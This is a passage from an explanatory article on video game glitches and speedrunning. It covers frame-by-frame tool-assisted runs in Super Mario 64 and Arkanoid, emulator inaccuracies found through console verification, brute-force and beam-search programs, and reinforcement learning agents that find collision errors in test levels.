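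*Super Mario 64* has about 75 times as many lines of code as *Super Mario Bros.* but only 3.6 times as many listed glitches. Lines in different programming languages aren't equivalent, and later programmers may have made fewer mistakes per line. Players may also have found a smaller share of the errors in the larger game. The lists don't show which of these explains the difference.

Attention also varies between games. HotHardware's *Super Mario 64's Secret Door Is Finally Opened After 28 Years* describes *Super Mario 64* as one of the most thoroughly dissected games ever, yet it still had a door that nobody had opened from outside. For an obscure game with a handful of runners, a year without finds mostly means that few people looked. Coverage of famous games skews the evidence the other way, because news sites report when a glitch turns up after 18 years, as Colp (2026) did in June for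 *Grand Theft Auto IV* in *We've been waiting so long for GTA 6 that someone just found*, but not when another year passes without one. The late finds therefore show that new glitches can turn up after long gaps, but not what share of long gaps end that way.

Record times don't reflect every major glitch, because speedrunners' rules exclude some of them. After runners found the earlier script skips in *San Andreas*, the community split its main category into one that allows them and one that doesn't. Most runners stayed with the slower category because they enjoyed it more. Its records still fall by seconds, even though runners know a way to skip most of the game.

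## Building a run frame by frame with an emulator

Someone making a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) has to find a fast route through a game but, unlike a live runner, does not have to perform it by hand. TAS authors usually work on an emulator, a program that imitates a console's hardware so that an ordinary computer can run its games. In the notation used earlier for the update loop, the game is a fixed function f, and the author looks for the shortest list of inputs a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that leads from the starting state s₀ to the end of the game. Authors may study f with any tool, but they may not change it.

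### The working loop

The work goes roughly like this:

1. The author loads a save state from the start of a short section, such as a single jump.
2. They choose the buttons and stick position for the next frame and advance the game by that one frame.
3. They read the character's position, speed and angle from memory.
4. If the attempt is behind the best one so far, they return to the save state and change something. If it is ahead, they keep the inputs and save a new state.
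5. When they can't improve the section any further, they join its inputs to the rest of the run.

In Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games*, the glitch researcher pannenkoek demonstrates how to get Mario onto a ledge in *Super Mario 64* without the jump button. Pannenkoek first stands Mario on the ledge to find the exact corner of the collision geometry to aim for. Pannenkoek then has Mario dive at that corner repeatedly, changing the angle by fractions of a degree, until the game pushes him up instead of away. The process takes minutes for a move that lasts seconds, and other single movements have taken up to 12 hours.

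Inspecting the game's memory can also explain a trick seen only on video. In one clip, a walking bomb vanished as Mario dived to grab it and reappeared nearby. Four or five people tried to recreate the scene without knowing which details mattered. The cause was a variable that stores the last position of whatever Mario is holding. If he grabs an object and bumps his head in the same frame, he drops it before the game updates the variable, so the object appears wherever he last held something.

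### Working among 10¹²⁶ sequences

On the TASVideos forum, someone asked whether a computer could find a five-minute run of *Super Mario 64* by trying everything. Another user, Zowayix, answered with a rough calculation. The Nintendo 64 controller has 14 buttons, which allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations per frame. At 30 frames a second, one second of play allows 16,384³⁰, or about 10¹²⁶, different sequences. A computer that tested a quintillion (10¹⁸) of them every second would need about 9 × 10¹⁰⁰ years to test them all.

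The real number of possible inputs is larger. Someone pointed out in a reply that the game uses only nine buttons but also reads an analogue stick with up to 65,536 positions. That allows up to 2²⁵, or about 34 million, inputs per frame and some 10²²⁵ sequences for each second of play, though the totals are lower if the game ignores positions near the centre of the stick.

Another user suggested splitting the run into events of about ten frames. If the best inputs for one event didn't depend on the others, a program could search the three events in a second one after another. Counting only the buttons, that would take 3 × 16,384¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁴² attempts, which is far fewer than searching the whole second at once but still far too many. People need very few attempts because they know which few inputs are worth trying. *Submission #10777* (HappyLee and Asumeh, 2026) lists 22,110 re-records for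 a run of 36,098 frames through the arcade version of *Super Mario Bros.*, or about 0.6 per frame.

Some of that knowledge comes from working through the code on paper. The notes at TASVideos on "1 Key", the short *Super Mario 64* run built around the Moat Door Skip, give an example from the castle's upper floor. Mario has to throw a punch beside a clock to recover his stored speed, but if the punch hits the wall, he bounces back and loses it. The game counts the punch as a hit if a point 50 units in front of him is within 5 units of the wall.

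Let θ be the angle between the direction Mario faces and the direction straight at the wall. A smaller θ is better, because he then needs less steering afterwards and can spend more of the stick's movement on gaining speed. Tyler Kehne combined the punch test with the formula for wall pushes and found that the speed must lie between these limits:

minimum = 103 × (cos θ − 0.9) / sin θ

maximum = 400 / cos θ

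Above the maximum, Mario passes through the wall. The notes list the limits for the angles that the team considered, including these:

| θ | Minimum speed | Maximum speed | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76° | 334.2 | 400.2 | Best in earlier runs |
| 1.58° | 371.7 | 400.2 | |
| 1.49° | 393.7 | 400.1 | Used in the run |
| 1.41° | 418.4 | 400.1 | Impossible |

The chosen angle leaves a range of about 6.5 units, and Mario loses 1 unit of speed in every frame of the punch, so he must arrive at a speed of almost exactly 400. The old route brought him there at 390. The game lets him slow down only in certain ways, such as losing 20 per cent in a jump or 2 per cent in some frames after landing, and no combination of these took him from the old starting speed of 710 to the required speed without losing time. Kehne found that a slower starting speed of about 670 worked, and the whole effort saved one frame.

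Authors can also control a game's random numbers. *Super Mario 64* takes its random numbers from a fixed cycle of 65,114 values, which determine things like where coins land. When Mario walks at a speed below 16 with the stick pushed far enough, his feet raise dust, and each puff moves the game four places along the cycle. Authors can often push the stick slightly less without changing his path, so they can use their inputs to choose when the dust appears and therefore which random numbers the game uses.

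Each section of a run depends on the game state left by the sections before it. The 1 Key team pasted parts of other players' input files into two of the fights with Bowser, but pasted inputs work only if the state matches in everything they depend on. An improvement early in a run can change the random numbers or the position of a moving platform, and so spoil a later section that was already finished. In Bowser in the Sky, the last level, gaining one frame at the start was fairly easy, but a rotating elevator further on could turn the gain into a loss.

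### A limit on live play

Anyone could copy a live runner's inputs into a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), so no live run can beat the fastest possible TAS under the same rules. A published TAS is a less reliable limit because it is only the fastest that anyone has found.

The gap between live records and tool-assisted speedruns (TASes) varies widely. The live record for *Super Mario Bros.* is two frames behind the best comparable TAS. For all 120 stars in *Super Mario 64*, Kotaku reported a live record of 1:35:25 in April 2026, set by Suigi after four hours of practice and five abandoned attempts. That time is 21 minutes slower than the TAS of the same year and 14 minutes slower than the one from 2012. A live runner has to play for an hour and a half without a serious mistake, and some TAS tricks require more exact positioning than anyone could achieve by hand.

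People often misjudge which tricks are too precise for a human. GoNintendo's *Super Mario Bros. speedrunner pulls of glitch thought to be impossible* describes a trick in level 4-2 that takes Mario through a row of blocks. It had appeared many times in tool-assisted runs, but many players thought no human could do it until a runner called Tole did. Kotaku reports that the quickest possible exit from the same level, known as "Lightning 4-2", also first appeared in tool-assisted runs. A tool-assisted run shows a live runner that a trick is possible and exactly which inputs produce it, so the runner only has to work on pressing them correctly.

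Some people do both kinds of running. In *Submission #9844*, Niftski and HappyLee (2025) improved a 2018 TAS of the Super Nintendo version of *Super Mario Bros.* by one frame. They entered a pipe two frames sooner but lost one of them because a squid-like enemy's movement slowed the console down.

### The 120-star run of 2026

The 2026 TAS of *Super Mario 64* replaced one that had stood for 14 years. Its notes at TASVideos list 48 contributors besides the authors, and one commenter put the total at 75. It takes 1:14:04 on a real console, compared with about 1:21:23 for its predecessor.

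The notes list times, excluding lag, for nearly every star in both runs. The table below uses the notes' adjusted times where a text box or camera change would distort the comparison.

| Star | 2012 (seconds) | 2026 (seconds) | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red coins and 100 coins, Snowman's Land | 71.03 | 41.83 | 29.20 |
| Red coins and 100 coins, Wet-Dry World | 80.67 | 55.97 | 24.70 |
| Quick Race Through Downtown | 31.80 | 12.87 | 18.93 |
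| Wing Mario Over the Rainbow | 51.93 | 37.07 | 14.86 |
| Frosty Slide for 8 Red Coins | 36.03 | 30.57 | 5.46 |
| Li'l Penguin Lost | 16.20 | 16.07 | 0.13 |
| Secret of the Haunted Books | 10.60 | 10.57 | 0.03 |
| Express Elevator | 7.10 | 7.10 | 0 |
| A-Maze-Ing Emergency Exit | 10.70 | 14.73 | −4.03 |

The gains are very uneven. Each of the 15 main levels has a star for collecting 100 coins, which the runs collect along with another star. These parts of the run account for about 175 seconds, or 40 per cent of the improvement. They are long, and there are many ways to get the coins. In Snowman's Land, the run duplicates an enemy called a moneybag by moving Mario in and out of its range on particular frames. It creates about 30 moneybags this way and takes their coins, without filling the game's graphics memory, which would crash the game.

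By contrast, 25 stars improved by less than half a second each, and Express Elevator did not improve at all. The 2012 run had already cut that star from 19.43 seconds to 7.10. Short stars leave little room for new ideas, and both teams may have reached the shortest possible time, but nobody has proved it.

The star A-Maze-Ing Emergency Exit now takes longer, but the change saves time overall because Mario now dies as he collects it, as he does in Tall, Tall Mountain. An author who only minimised the time for each star would have rejected this change, so subgoals can hide improvements as well as make them easier to find.

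The 2012 authors also published a list of improvements they had found too late to include. The notes at TASVideos list a possible saving of 3 frames for Li'l Penguin Lost, where the new run saves 4, and about 18 frames for Frosty Slide, where it saves 164. They expected to save about a second on the 100-coin star in Bob-omb Battlefield, and that part of the new run is 16.8 seconds faster. Their estimates covered refinements to the methods they already had and could not allow for methods that nobody had thought of yet.

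The later history of 1 Key followed the same pattern. From 2017 to 2019, several people improved it by a few frames at a time. Then dabs saved 149 frames at once with a trick that bad_boot had found while working on a different challenge. In this trick, the game starts to squash Mario but doesn't finish, and he keeps his speed.

### Where the emulator and the console differ

An emulator is a model of the console, so a search that uses one can exploit errors in the emulator as well as in the game. The 2012 run takes 1:20:41 on the emulator Mupen, 42 seconds less than on a real Nintendo 64. About 14 seconds of the difference comes from the frame rate, which is 60 frames a second on the emulator but about 59.828 on the console. Most of the rest probably comes from lag, which occurs when the console can't finish a frame in time and shows the previous picture again. Mupen doesn't reproduce these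 delays accurately.

For most Nintendo 64 games, such an error would ruin the run. Bigbass, who builds equipment for replaying inputs, explains why in *Console Verification R & D*, a discussion that began with a survey by Alyosha. Games typically read the controller 60 times a second. If a frame takes 17 milliseconds instead of 16.7, the game reads the controller again before the frame is finished, then discards the extra input. If an emulator puts the slow frame in a different place, a different input is discarded, and everything after that happens at the wrong time. *Super Mario 64* doesn't read the controller again after a slow frame, so lag lengthens the run without changing what Mario does.

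However, lag changes which run is fastest. rcombs, who did some engineering for the 1 Key team, found every frame with lag by recording when a real console read inputs. IsaacA then changed the camera in one section, which added 5 frames of input but removed 8 frames of lag. On an emulator without that lag, the change would make the run 5 frames slower. The team optimised for the console, so their run is not the shortest possible list of inputs.

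A more serious error was that no emulator at the time reproduced the crashes in parallel universes. The number conversion that crashes the console only gives a wrong value on Intel processors, and every emulator did the same. A run that worked in an emulator could therefore crash on the console. For most of the project, Kehne and the console testers had to find safe routes by experiment. Peter Fedak eventually found the cause with a cartridge that wrote crash data to a save file.

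Playback times on the console also vary slightly. In five playbacks of the 2026 run with stereo sound, the time ranged from 1:14:04.45 to 1:14:04.57. Mono sound reduces lag, which made the run about 0.8 seconds faster. Another tester got 1:14:04.43, and the authors settled on 1:14:04.44, which was within the expected range and equals 4,444.44 seconds.

### Checking a run on real hardware

In console verification, people check a run by connecting a replay device to the console in place of a controller. According to a guide at TASVideos, the device usually stays in sync by counting the console's requests for input and sending the next input each time. Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* recounts that replay devices became practical as faster computers made accurate emulation possible.

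The author's file often needs converting before a device can play it back on a console, because it holds one input per frame and a console may read the controller more or less often than that. On the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), some games read the controller several times in one frame when they play certain sounds. The device must detect these repeated reads and send the same input each time, typically for about 8 milliseconds, or it will run ahead of the game.

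When a run fails, the inputs continue but no longer fit what is happening on the screen. In a log of such failures, Alyosha, in *Console De-Verified*, describes a *Zelda* run in which the hero walks over a pit on the emulator but falls into it on the console. The cause was the contents of memory when the console started. Alyosha and other contributors traced failures to several sources:

- **The emulator.** A run of *Wario Land II* leaves the level and reads video memory at the very moment the graphics chip releases it. The emulator got this wrong, so the run finished the level there but not on the console. In another game, the error went the other way, and the character beat the level only on the console.
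- **Memory at start-up.** Some games use whatever is in memory when the power comes on to choose their random numbers. For a *Donkey Kong* run, the author had to fill the memory using a different cartridge before each playback.
- **The replay.** In *Avenging Spirit*, the character missed a jump because the inputs arrived slightly too early or too late. A tiny correction to the conversion fixed it.

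Some failures have no clear explanation. According to a post at TASVideos, a run of *Mega Man X* on the Super Nintendo went wrong in the same fight in three attempts, with slightly different results each time. The console's sound chip has its own clock, and its timing can vary from one start to the next.

Authors can sometimes repair a run that fails on the console without making it slower. According to a TASVideos thread, GhostSonic changed a few inputs at the very end of a *Super Mario World* run, and the new version worked on both the emulator and the console in the same 5,994 frames. If a repaired run no longer works on the emulator, the site has to decide which version counts. One forum user argued for the console version, since a run that needs an inaccurate emulator depends on a fault. Others replied that far more people can play and study the emulator version. The site's rule forbids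 exploiting emulator bugs but does not require exact timing, so a run can fail on the console and remain published.

This rule makes sense for a hobby, but a failed run is still evidence of a difference that somebody has to explain. Alyosha started the log because these runs tend to reach unusual hardware behaviour that emulator developers' test programs don't cover. The *Wario Land II* author found an error while trying to finish a level, not to test a graphics chip.

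Developers have made some of these checks routine. The NES emulator FCEUX has an option that fills memory with random values at the start. Bigbass found that with this option on, some runs that had always worked failed on some attempts. In *Mickey Mousecapade*, for example, enemies appeared in different places. TiKevin83 turned 41 console-verified runs into an automatic test suite for a Game Boy emulator. At least two of the runs failed, and another developer suspected that the cause was the way the test played back the inputs.

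## Search programs that play the original game

HappyLee and Asumeh returned to a save state about 22,000 times while building their run through the arcade version of *Super Mario Bros.* A program returned to a save state 2.5 trillion times for a 2023 run of *Arkanoid* (1987), a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks. The program loaded a state, tried an input, scored the outcome, and kept or discarded it. It had no training and did not improve with practice.

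### How the search works

No program can try every sequence of inputs, but it doesn't need to. *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals*, a post on the TASVideos forum, points out that many sequences are absurd. If Mario only has to run right, there is no point in repeatedly pressing and releasing "right", so a search can skip such inputs.

Many of the remaining sequences lead to the same state. Suppose a paddle can move one step left, move one step right or stay put each frame, and the ball will not come back for 20 frames. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of moves, but the paddle can end up in only 41 places. If nothing else in the game depends on how the paddle got there, a program needs to keep only one state for each place.

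JaffarPlus, by the TAS author eien86, is a search program for games on several old consoles. In outline, a search of this kind runs as follows:

```
current = [starting save state]
seen    = {fingerprint of starting save state}

repeat:
    next = []
    for each state S in current:
        for each allowed input a:
            load S, apply a, run one frame; call the result T
            if T breaks a rule (such as "ball lost"): discard T
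            else if fingerprint(T) is in seen: discard T
            else:
                add fingerprint(T) to seen
                if T reaches the goal: output its inputs and stop
                compute reward(T) and add T to next
    sort next by reward, highest first
    drop the states at the end that do not fit in memory
    current = next
```

The fingerprint is a short number computed from the parts of memory that matter, so the program can recognise a repeated state without storing every old one in full. If the author leaves out a variable that matters later, the program will throw away states that only look like duplicates. The author also writes a formula for each game to calculate the reward, such as the number of blocks broken so far.

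All the states in `current` are the same number of frames into the game, so the first to reach the goal is the fastest of those the program kept. In a thread at TASVideos, eien86 calls JaffarPlus "breadth-first", meaning it advances all its states together. Once memory fills, it becomes a beam search, which keeps only the states with the highest rewards at each step. With unlimited memory, the reward would make no difference, and the search would always find the fastest sequence its rules allow.

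Speed matters as much as memory, and emulators are slow because they imitate a whole console. *Super Mario 64 bruteforcers*, by FramePerfection, avoids this by compiling parts of the game's reconstructed source code into small programs that try to improve sections of an existing TAS. Players also report that Scattershot, another search program for *Super Mario 64*, has beaten human authors in the level Whomp's Fortress.

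### A year on six cores

*Arkanoid* has 36 levels, the last of which is a boss fight. Baxter's 2007 tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) finished all 36 in 12:26.80 and was still the fastest when Chef_Stef, whose notes are on TASVideos, wanted to see whether a program could beat it by brute force.

A first attempt, about 1,500 lines of script running on an emulator, tested thousands of paths an hour, but Chef_Stef needed billions. Chef_Stef then disassembled the game's machine code, picked out the routines that affect play, and rewrote them in C++ without the graphics and sound. To check the copy, Chef_Stef fed it Baxter's inputs and compared its memory with the emulator's, fixing the many small differences this exposed until the whole run played back perfectly.

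That check covers only the states that Baxter's run passed through. The program also turned its solutions into input files for the emulator. Running those files would have revealed an error in the copy that made a bad solution look good, but not one that made a good solution look bad.

To reduce the number of branches, Chef_Stef had the program choose inputs only at "decision points", the moments when the player can change what happens next:

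- When launching the ball, the program can use 48 paddle positions and delay the launch by up to about 100 frames, which gives 4,800 options.
- When the ball comes back, the paddle can return it in up to 12 ways.
- When the ball breaks a block that holds a power-up, the paddle's position (48 options) helps determine which power-up appears.
- The paddle can catch a falling power-up on any of 10 frames.
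- When an enemy enters, the paddle's position determines whether it uses the left or the right gate. The program can also ignore the enemy.

Such moments come only once or twice a second. Chef_Stef estimated that this left about 10¹⁵ possibilities in a ten-second level. If the program could have pressed any combination of the eight buttons in each of the 600 frames, there would have been 256⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹⁴⁴⁵.

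The program abandoned any branch that fell behind the best known time or lost a ball. Never losing a ball was one of the goals Chef_Stef kept from Baxter's run. After about a year on six processor cores, the program produced a run of 11:11.18, more than a minute faster than Baxter's. It matched Baxter's time in levels 8 and 26 and beat it in every other level before the boss.

Chef_Stef considered six levels optimal, barring a mistake in the program or the copied engine. In 11 others, the search relied on assumptions that were unlikely to be wrong. Level 6, for example, is optimal unless some solution breaks 18 blocks in the last 88 frames. The rest relied on less certain assumptions. In level 4, for example, the program always launched the ball at once, because trying every delay would have taken years.

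### A month on 64 cores

Four years later, *Submission #8315* (eien86, 2023) beat this run by 905 frames, or 15 seconds. JaffarPlus had just cut 182 frames from a 16-year-old level-skipping run of the same game, according to *Submission #8297* (eien86, 2023).

For the full game, eien86 ran the original program in an emulator at about 1.2 million states a second for about a month on 64 cores. That equals 5.3 years on a single core, compared with 6 for Chef_Stef's search on different processors. JaffarPlus could put the paddle anywhere within reach when the ball was low enough to hit, instead of choosing among a few angles. To limit branching, eien86 let the paddle move left or right but never stand still.

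The times for each level show where the improvement came from. The table groups the levels by how thoroughly Chef_Stef had searched them. Chef_Stef's notes list level 21 in two groups, and the table counts it as exhaustively searched.

| Chef_Stef's search | Levels | Faster in 2023 | Equal | Slower | Frames saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| With safe assumptions | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 143 |
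| With bolder assumptions | 18 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 747 |
| Not classified | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

More than four fifths of the gain came from levels where Chef_Stef had made the boldest guesses. But eien86 also beat two of the six "optimal" times, by 14 frames in level 13 and 10 in the boss level. Chef_Stef's search had been exhaustive only within its own rules, which forbade losing a ball and allowed choices only at the listed decision points. It also started each level from one particular score. The game's random numbers depend partly on the hundreds digit of the score, so the fastest possible time for a level can depend on the starting score.

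A TAS author called Sand compared the two runs in a thread at TASVideos. In round 32, the new run is 16 frames faster and loses a ball. The multiball power-up puts several balls in play, so the player can lose one without losing a life, but Chef_Stef's program would have abandoned the branch at that point. In round 24, the two runs look identical until the new one catches a power-up a frame or two sooner, and it gains 9 frames. This choice is on Chef_Stef's list, yet the older search missed the improvement. Sand could not explain why, and the reason is still unclear.

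### The points tally

In round 23, the newer search broke the last block more than a second sooner than Chef_Stef's run but finished the level 26 frames later.

The game doesn't move on until it has added all the player's points to the score. New points go into a waiting total. In each frame, the game transfers 10 points from that total to the score if the total's tens digit is above zero, and 100 otherwise. A total of 1,350 takes 18 frames, 5 to transfer the 50 and 13 to transfer the 1,300. Earning more points can shorten the wait, since 250 points take 7 frames and 300 take only 3.

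Chef_Stef's program timed each level to the end of this tally. Its solution to round 23 broke blocks at a steady rate, so the game could transfer most of the points while the ball was still in play. The waiting total never went above 13,010, which takes 131 frames to clear. eien86 didn't know about the mechanism, and JaffarPlus counted a level as finished when the last block broke. Its solution broke many blocks in a burst at the end, and the waiting total reached 33,040, which takes 334 frames to clear.

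### Pruning errors and reward errors

The lost ball in round 32 exposed a pruning error, in which a rule discards a branch that contains a better solution. Round 23 exposed a reward error, in which the program keeps the wrong states because its author's formula measures the wrong thing. Neither kind of error produces a warning, and people noticed these two only because a different search had found a faster solution in each round.

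Sand suggested finding the cause in such cases by following the faster solution step by step through the search that missed it. If the program never tries one of the inputs, or a rule discards one of the states, the fault is in the pruning. If the program reaches a state but ranks it too low to keep, the fault is in the reward.

A poor reward formula and a rule that discards useful branches need different remedies. A bigger computer can make up for a poor formula by keeping more of the low-ranked states, provided the program still recognises the right finish, but it can't recover a branch that a rule always discards. Relaxing the rule restores the branch but gives the program more states to search.

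*Submission #9448* (eien86 and Chef_Stef, 2025) describes a later run that the two made together, which takes 10:20.61, another 35.5 seconds faster. Their search combines JaffarPlus with Chef_Stef's copy of the engine and times each level to the end of the tally. It also uses the dial controller that originally came with Arkanoid, which the earlier searches had left out. eien86 tried it in an emulator and later could not remember why. The game accepts any dial position at once, so the paddle can jump across the screen from one frame to the next. No search limited to the ordinary controller could have found this.

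The dial also allowed each level to be optimised separately. The random numbers depend on the paddle's position as well as the score, and the dial offers 160 positions, enough to get the required number from any score. With the ordinary controller, the fastest solution to a level could leave a score that gave bad random numbers later, and Chef_Stef had given up 7 frames in level 16 and 5 in level 29 to avoid this. To be sure of the best run, a search would have had to consider all 100 combinations of starting and final hundreds digits for each level.

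Even so, Sand found that round 23 took exactly as long as in 2023, 26 frames longer than in 2019. In the discussion at TASVideos, eien86 said the probable cause was a reward error combined with too little memory. The reward formula doesn't subtract enough for points still waiting, so states that will finish late rank too high. The server's 384 gigabytes of memory then fill up, and the program discards the states that would have won.

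A reward error can also stop a search completely. Antithesis, which sells automated software testing, has used its system to play Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) games since its early days. In *Tetris*, the goal was to clear enough lines to make the level counter roll over from 255 to 0. The system tried random moves from saved states and kept the best state for each combination of the number of pieces so far and the last piece's column. Its reward formula included 30 points for each cleared line.

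In April 2025, the search advanced quickly through the levels, then got stuck at level 160. Garbage characters appeared on the screen at that level, so the engineer assumed that the game itself was breaking down. In January 2026, the engineer printed the line count that the system was using and saw it drop from 1,599 to 1,000.

The game stores the hundreds of the line count as an ordinary number in one byte. At 1,600 lines that number is 16, which is written "10" in base 16. Antithesis's code read this as decimal 10, so reaching 1,600 lines lowered the state's score by about 18,000 points, and the system discarded the state. The mistake dated from 2020 but had no effect below 1,600 lines. According to Antithesis, the search reached the rollover soon after the engineer corrected the mistake.

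### Random inputs

A program that looks for glitches needs a way to choose inputs other than aiming for the fastest time. The simplest way is to press buttons at random, with no goal.

In *fuzz testing for finding glitches*, IdeaMagnate describes coming to this approach by accident. Someone needed a file of inputs to test a movie editor, so IdeaMagnate filled one with random numbers and then, out of curiosity, played it back in *Pulseman*, a platform game. The character soon jumped through a diagonal surface, which IdeaMagnate had thought impossible. IdeaMagnate then wrote a fuzzer that presses each button with a chosen probability for a chosen number of frames. The fuzzer found half of a movement glitch that players already knew and a new glitch that lets the character jump about 16 pixels higher than normal.

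These glitches need only a few unusual presses close together. Random input is much worse at tasks that require not pressing a button for a long time. In *Metroid* (1986), the player has to fire five missiles at a red door to open it. If a program starts a one-minute walk to the door with exactly five missiles and fires by accident in only 1 per cent of frames, its chance of arriving with all five is 0.99³⁶⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁶.

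One way around this is to start from play that already gets far into the game. *nesfuzz* (Lewis, 2019) is a fuzzer for NES games that takes an existing TAS as its sample input.

Cook and colleagues tested random search on a glitch they already knew. In *Celeste Classic* (2015), a platform game for PICO-8, spikes kill the character only if she is moving towards them. She can therefore jump up through them from below, touch the floor to restore her mid-air dash, and jump again. Players call this a spike jump.

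The test used a version of a training game that the program could instantly reset to a room with a spike pit. The program generated random lists of inputs, with a new input only every fifth frame, then played each list and scored the result. It rediscovered the spike jump after what Cook and colleagues call a short series of runs.

They point out that this differs from hunting for glitches, because they had chosen a room where the trick works and knew what success looked like. To find another way across, they would have to stop the program from using the spike jump, which is difficult because the jump works with many different timings and with useless inputs mixed in. They suggest rewarding only runs that are faster than the spike jump, or building situations that nobody knows how to beat. They also built a version of the program that favours new states. It played three small PICO-8 games,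 but they report no new glitches.

### Walking everywhere

Developers can search their own levels more directly, because they can call the movement code without going through a controller. Casey Muratori did this for *The Witness* (2016), a puzzle game set on an island, with a program called Walk Monster that tested by brute force where the player could go. Muratori writes in *A Cliffside Cliffhanger* that it was the first code he wrote for the game.

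Darken's *Level Annotation and Test by Autonomous Exploration* describes a similar tool. An automatic explorer walks through a level, maps the points it can reach, and flags places where it gets stuck or falls off so that a designer can look at them. It moves by the same rules as the player's character. If it used simpler rules, it could miss gaps that a player fits through or report gaps that no player can reach.

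A program can easily detect when the player gets stuck or falls off. Detecting a spot that the player can reach but shouldn't is harder, because the program would need information about what the designer intended.

Walk Monster was a first step towards rewriting the movement code. *Killing the Walk Monster* (Muratori, 2018) calls the system that shipped with the game "provably robust". A viewer quoted in Handmade Hero's *Final Collision Resolution Design* asked why the game didn't confine the player to a map of walkable surfaces, which would have made the brute-force testing unnecessary.

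Even perfect movement code prevents only errors in movement. Less than a week after *The Witness* came out, players were skipping parts of it by solving puzzle panels from a distance, wherever they could stand with a clear line of sight to the panel.

### Antithesis and *Metroid*

Antithesis's work on *Super Mario Bros.* shows that a search can work with little information about a game. The system received only Mario's position and the current level, and Antithesis says it can find a way to finish the game in about 45 minutes on a 2018 workstation processor. It also clipped through walls and reached World -1.

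The red door made *Metroid* harder. The system divided the map into small areas, or buckets, and spent about equal effort on each. It found missiles but soon fired them at enemies, so it kept reaching the door with too few to open it.

Antithesis's system kept one state per position and replaced it whenever it reached the same position with more missiles. Antithesis had considered making a separate bucket for every combination of position and missile count. This would eventually have put a character with five missiles in front of the door, but it would also have multiplied the number of buckets and left less computing time for each. Requiring five missiles at all times would have ruled out places that a player can reach only by using some.

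That created a new problem, because when the system finds a better route to an early position, every later state it has saved was still reached by the worse route. The engineers therefore stored the positions as a network, with the best known route to each, so that the system could focus on the positions where an improvement would help most. With this change, the system got through the door, learned to collect health and missiles from endless streams of weak enemies, and finished the game.

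The system had already used glitches to get past the door. The reward neither favoured nor penalised glitches, and a position behind the door counted as a new bucket however the character got there. According to Antithesis, the system could pass through walls and leave the level more or less at will. It used repeated bomb jumps to enter part of the game out of order, and its map includes a room that does not exist. People noticed the room by looking at the map, because the system had no rule for telling it from a real one.

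### Exploits unknown to speedrunners

In a post for April Fool's Day 2024, Antithesis wrote that its system had found bugs and exploits in these games, "including a few that are unknown to human speedrunners." The post is partly a joke, but the company presents its results as real. The post does not name the exploits.

The tricks that Antithesis describes in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Metroid* do not obviously support the claim. Players have known about World -1 since the 1980s, and the company calls bomb jumping a favourite technique of speedrunners. Some of the wall clips may be new, but Antithesis does not give the positions or inputs a runner would need to check.

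It has described three glitches in *Tetris* for which it found no reference online:

- At level 255, the game can freeze while the score changes from 999999 to "FBFBFB".
- At level 160, garbage characters briefly appear on the screen.
- A few levels before the rollover, the colours of the whole screen can go wrong.

The search reached these levels only in 2025 and 2026, so the glitches it found there can't be the finds that the company announced in 2024. They also aren't exploits, since none of them helps the player.

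The *Tetris* runs may contain an unintended exploit. Late in one run, the game had dealt far more of the long straight pieces, the most useful kind, than of the awkward S and Z shapes. The player's inputs affect the game's random numbers, and the system kept the states that scored best. Antithesis suggests that the surviving inputs, including odd nudges of a falling piece to one side and back, happened to bring better pieces later. TAS authors deliberately manipulate random numbers in the same way.

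## Reinforcement learning agents as game testers

Search programs like JaffarPlus start from scratch on every problem, but a reinforcement learning (RL) agent stores what it learns in a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent can observe. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers. At first, the agent acts almost at random. After each batch of play, the training program adjusts the numbers to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely.

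A human tester knows that walls are solid and doors are for walking through, and so rarely tries to walk through every wall. A reinforcement learning agent starts without this knowledge. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), from the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), argue that this helps it find exploits. If a route through a wall earns more reward than a route through a door, the agent learns to go through the wall. But it doesn't learn to repeat actions that don't raise its reward, so the errors it finds depend largely on the reward formula.

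### Rewarding progress towards a goal

Bergdahl and colleagues built small test levels for first-person shooters, in which the agent had to reach marked goals. It earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. If d_t is the distance to the goal after step t and c is a positive constant, the reward is

r_t = c(d_{t−1} − d_t)

Over T steps, these rewards sum to c(d₀ − d_T) because the intermediate distances cancel, so every route that ends at the goal earns the same total. The agent still prefers short routes because RL methods usually give later rewards less weight, maximising r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1.

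In one level, a wall had no collision mesh, so characters could walk through it. EA's usual scripted test bots follow a navigation mesh, a map of the walkable surfaces prepared in advance. This map went around the wall, so the scripted bot did too. The RL agent had no navigation mesh and learned to walk straight through the wall. The direct route earned reward from the first step, while a detour would have started with a penalty for moving away from the goal.

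The agent also received a list of numbers rather than the picture a human player sees. The list included the distance to the nearest obstacle in 12 directions. Engines usually measure such distances against the collision geometry. If this one did, the agent could not detect the faulty wall and walked through what it registered as open space.

The missing mesh was deliberate, so the experiment shows that an agent will take a shortcut that lies on its way, but not how many shortcuts it would find in a real game. After 5 million steps of training, the agent's positions were spread evenly over the level. By the end of training, it kept to a nearly optimal path and would have missed a hole in any other wall. Testers who want to find many errors should therefore study the whole training record as well as the finished agent. In a second level with five spots where a player could get stuck, Bergdahl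 and colleagues located all five from the places where agents ran out of time during training.

The agent needed 88.2 million frames to reach 80 per cent of the maximum reward in the level with the faulty wall, and 342 million in a level with moving platforms. The system made about 10,000 decisions a second and repeated each one three times, a rate that Bergdahl and colleagues compare to 3,000 people playing at once. At that speed, 88.2 million frames take about 50 minutes if the repeats count as frames, or about two and a half hours if they don't.

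### Rewarding new places

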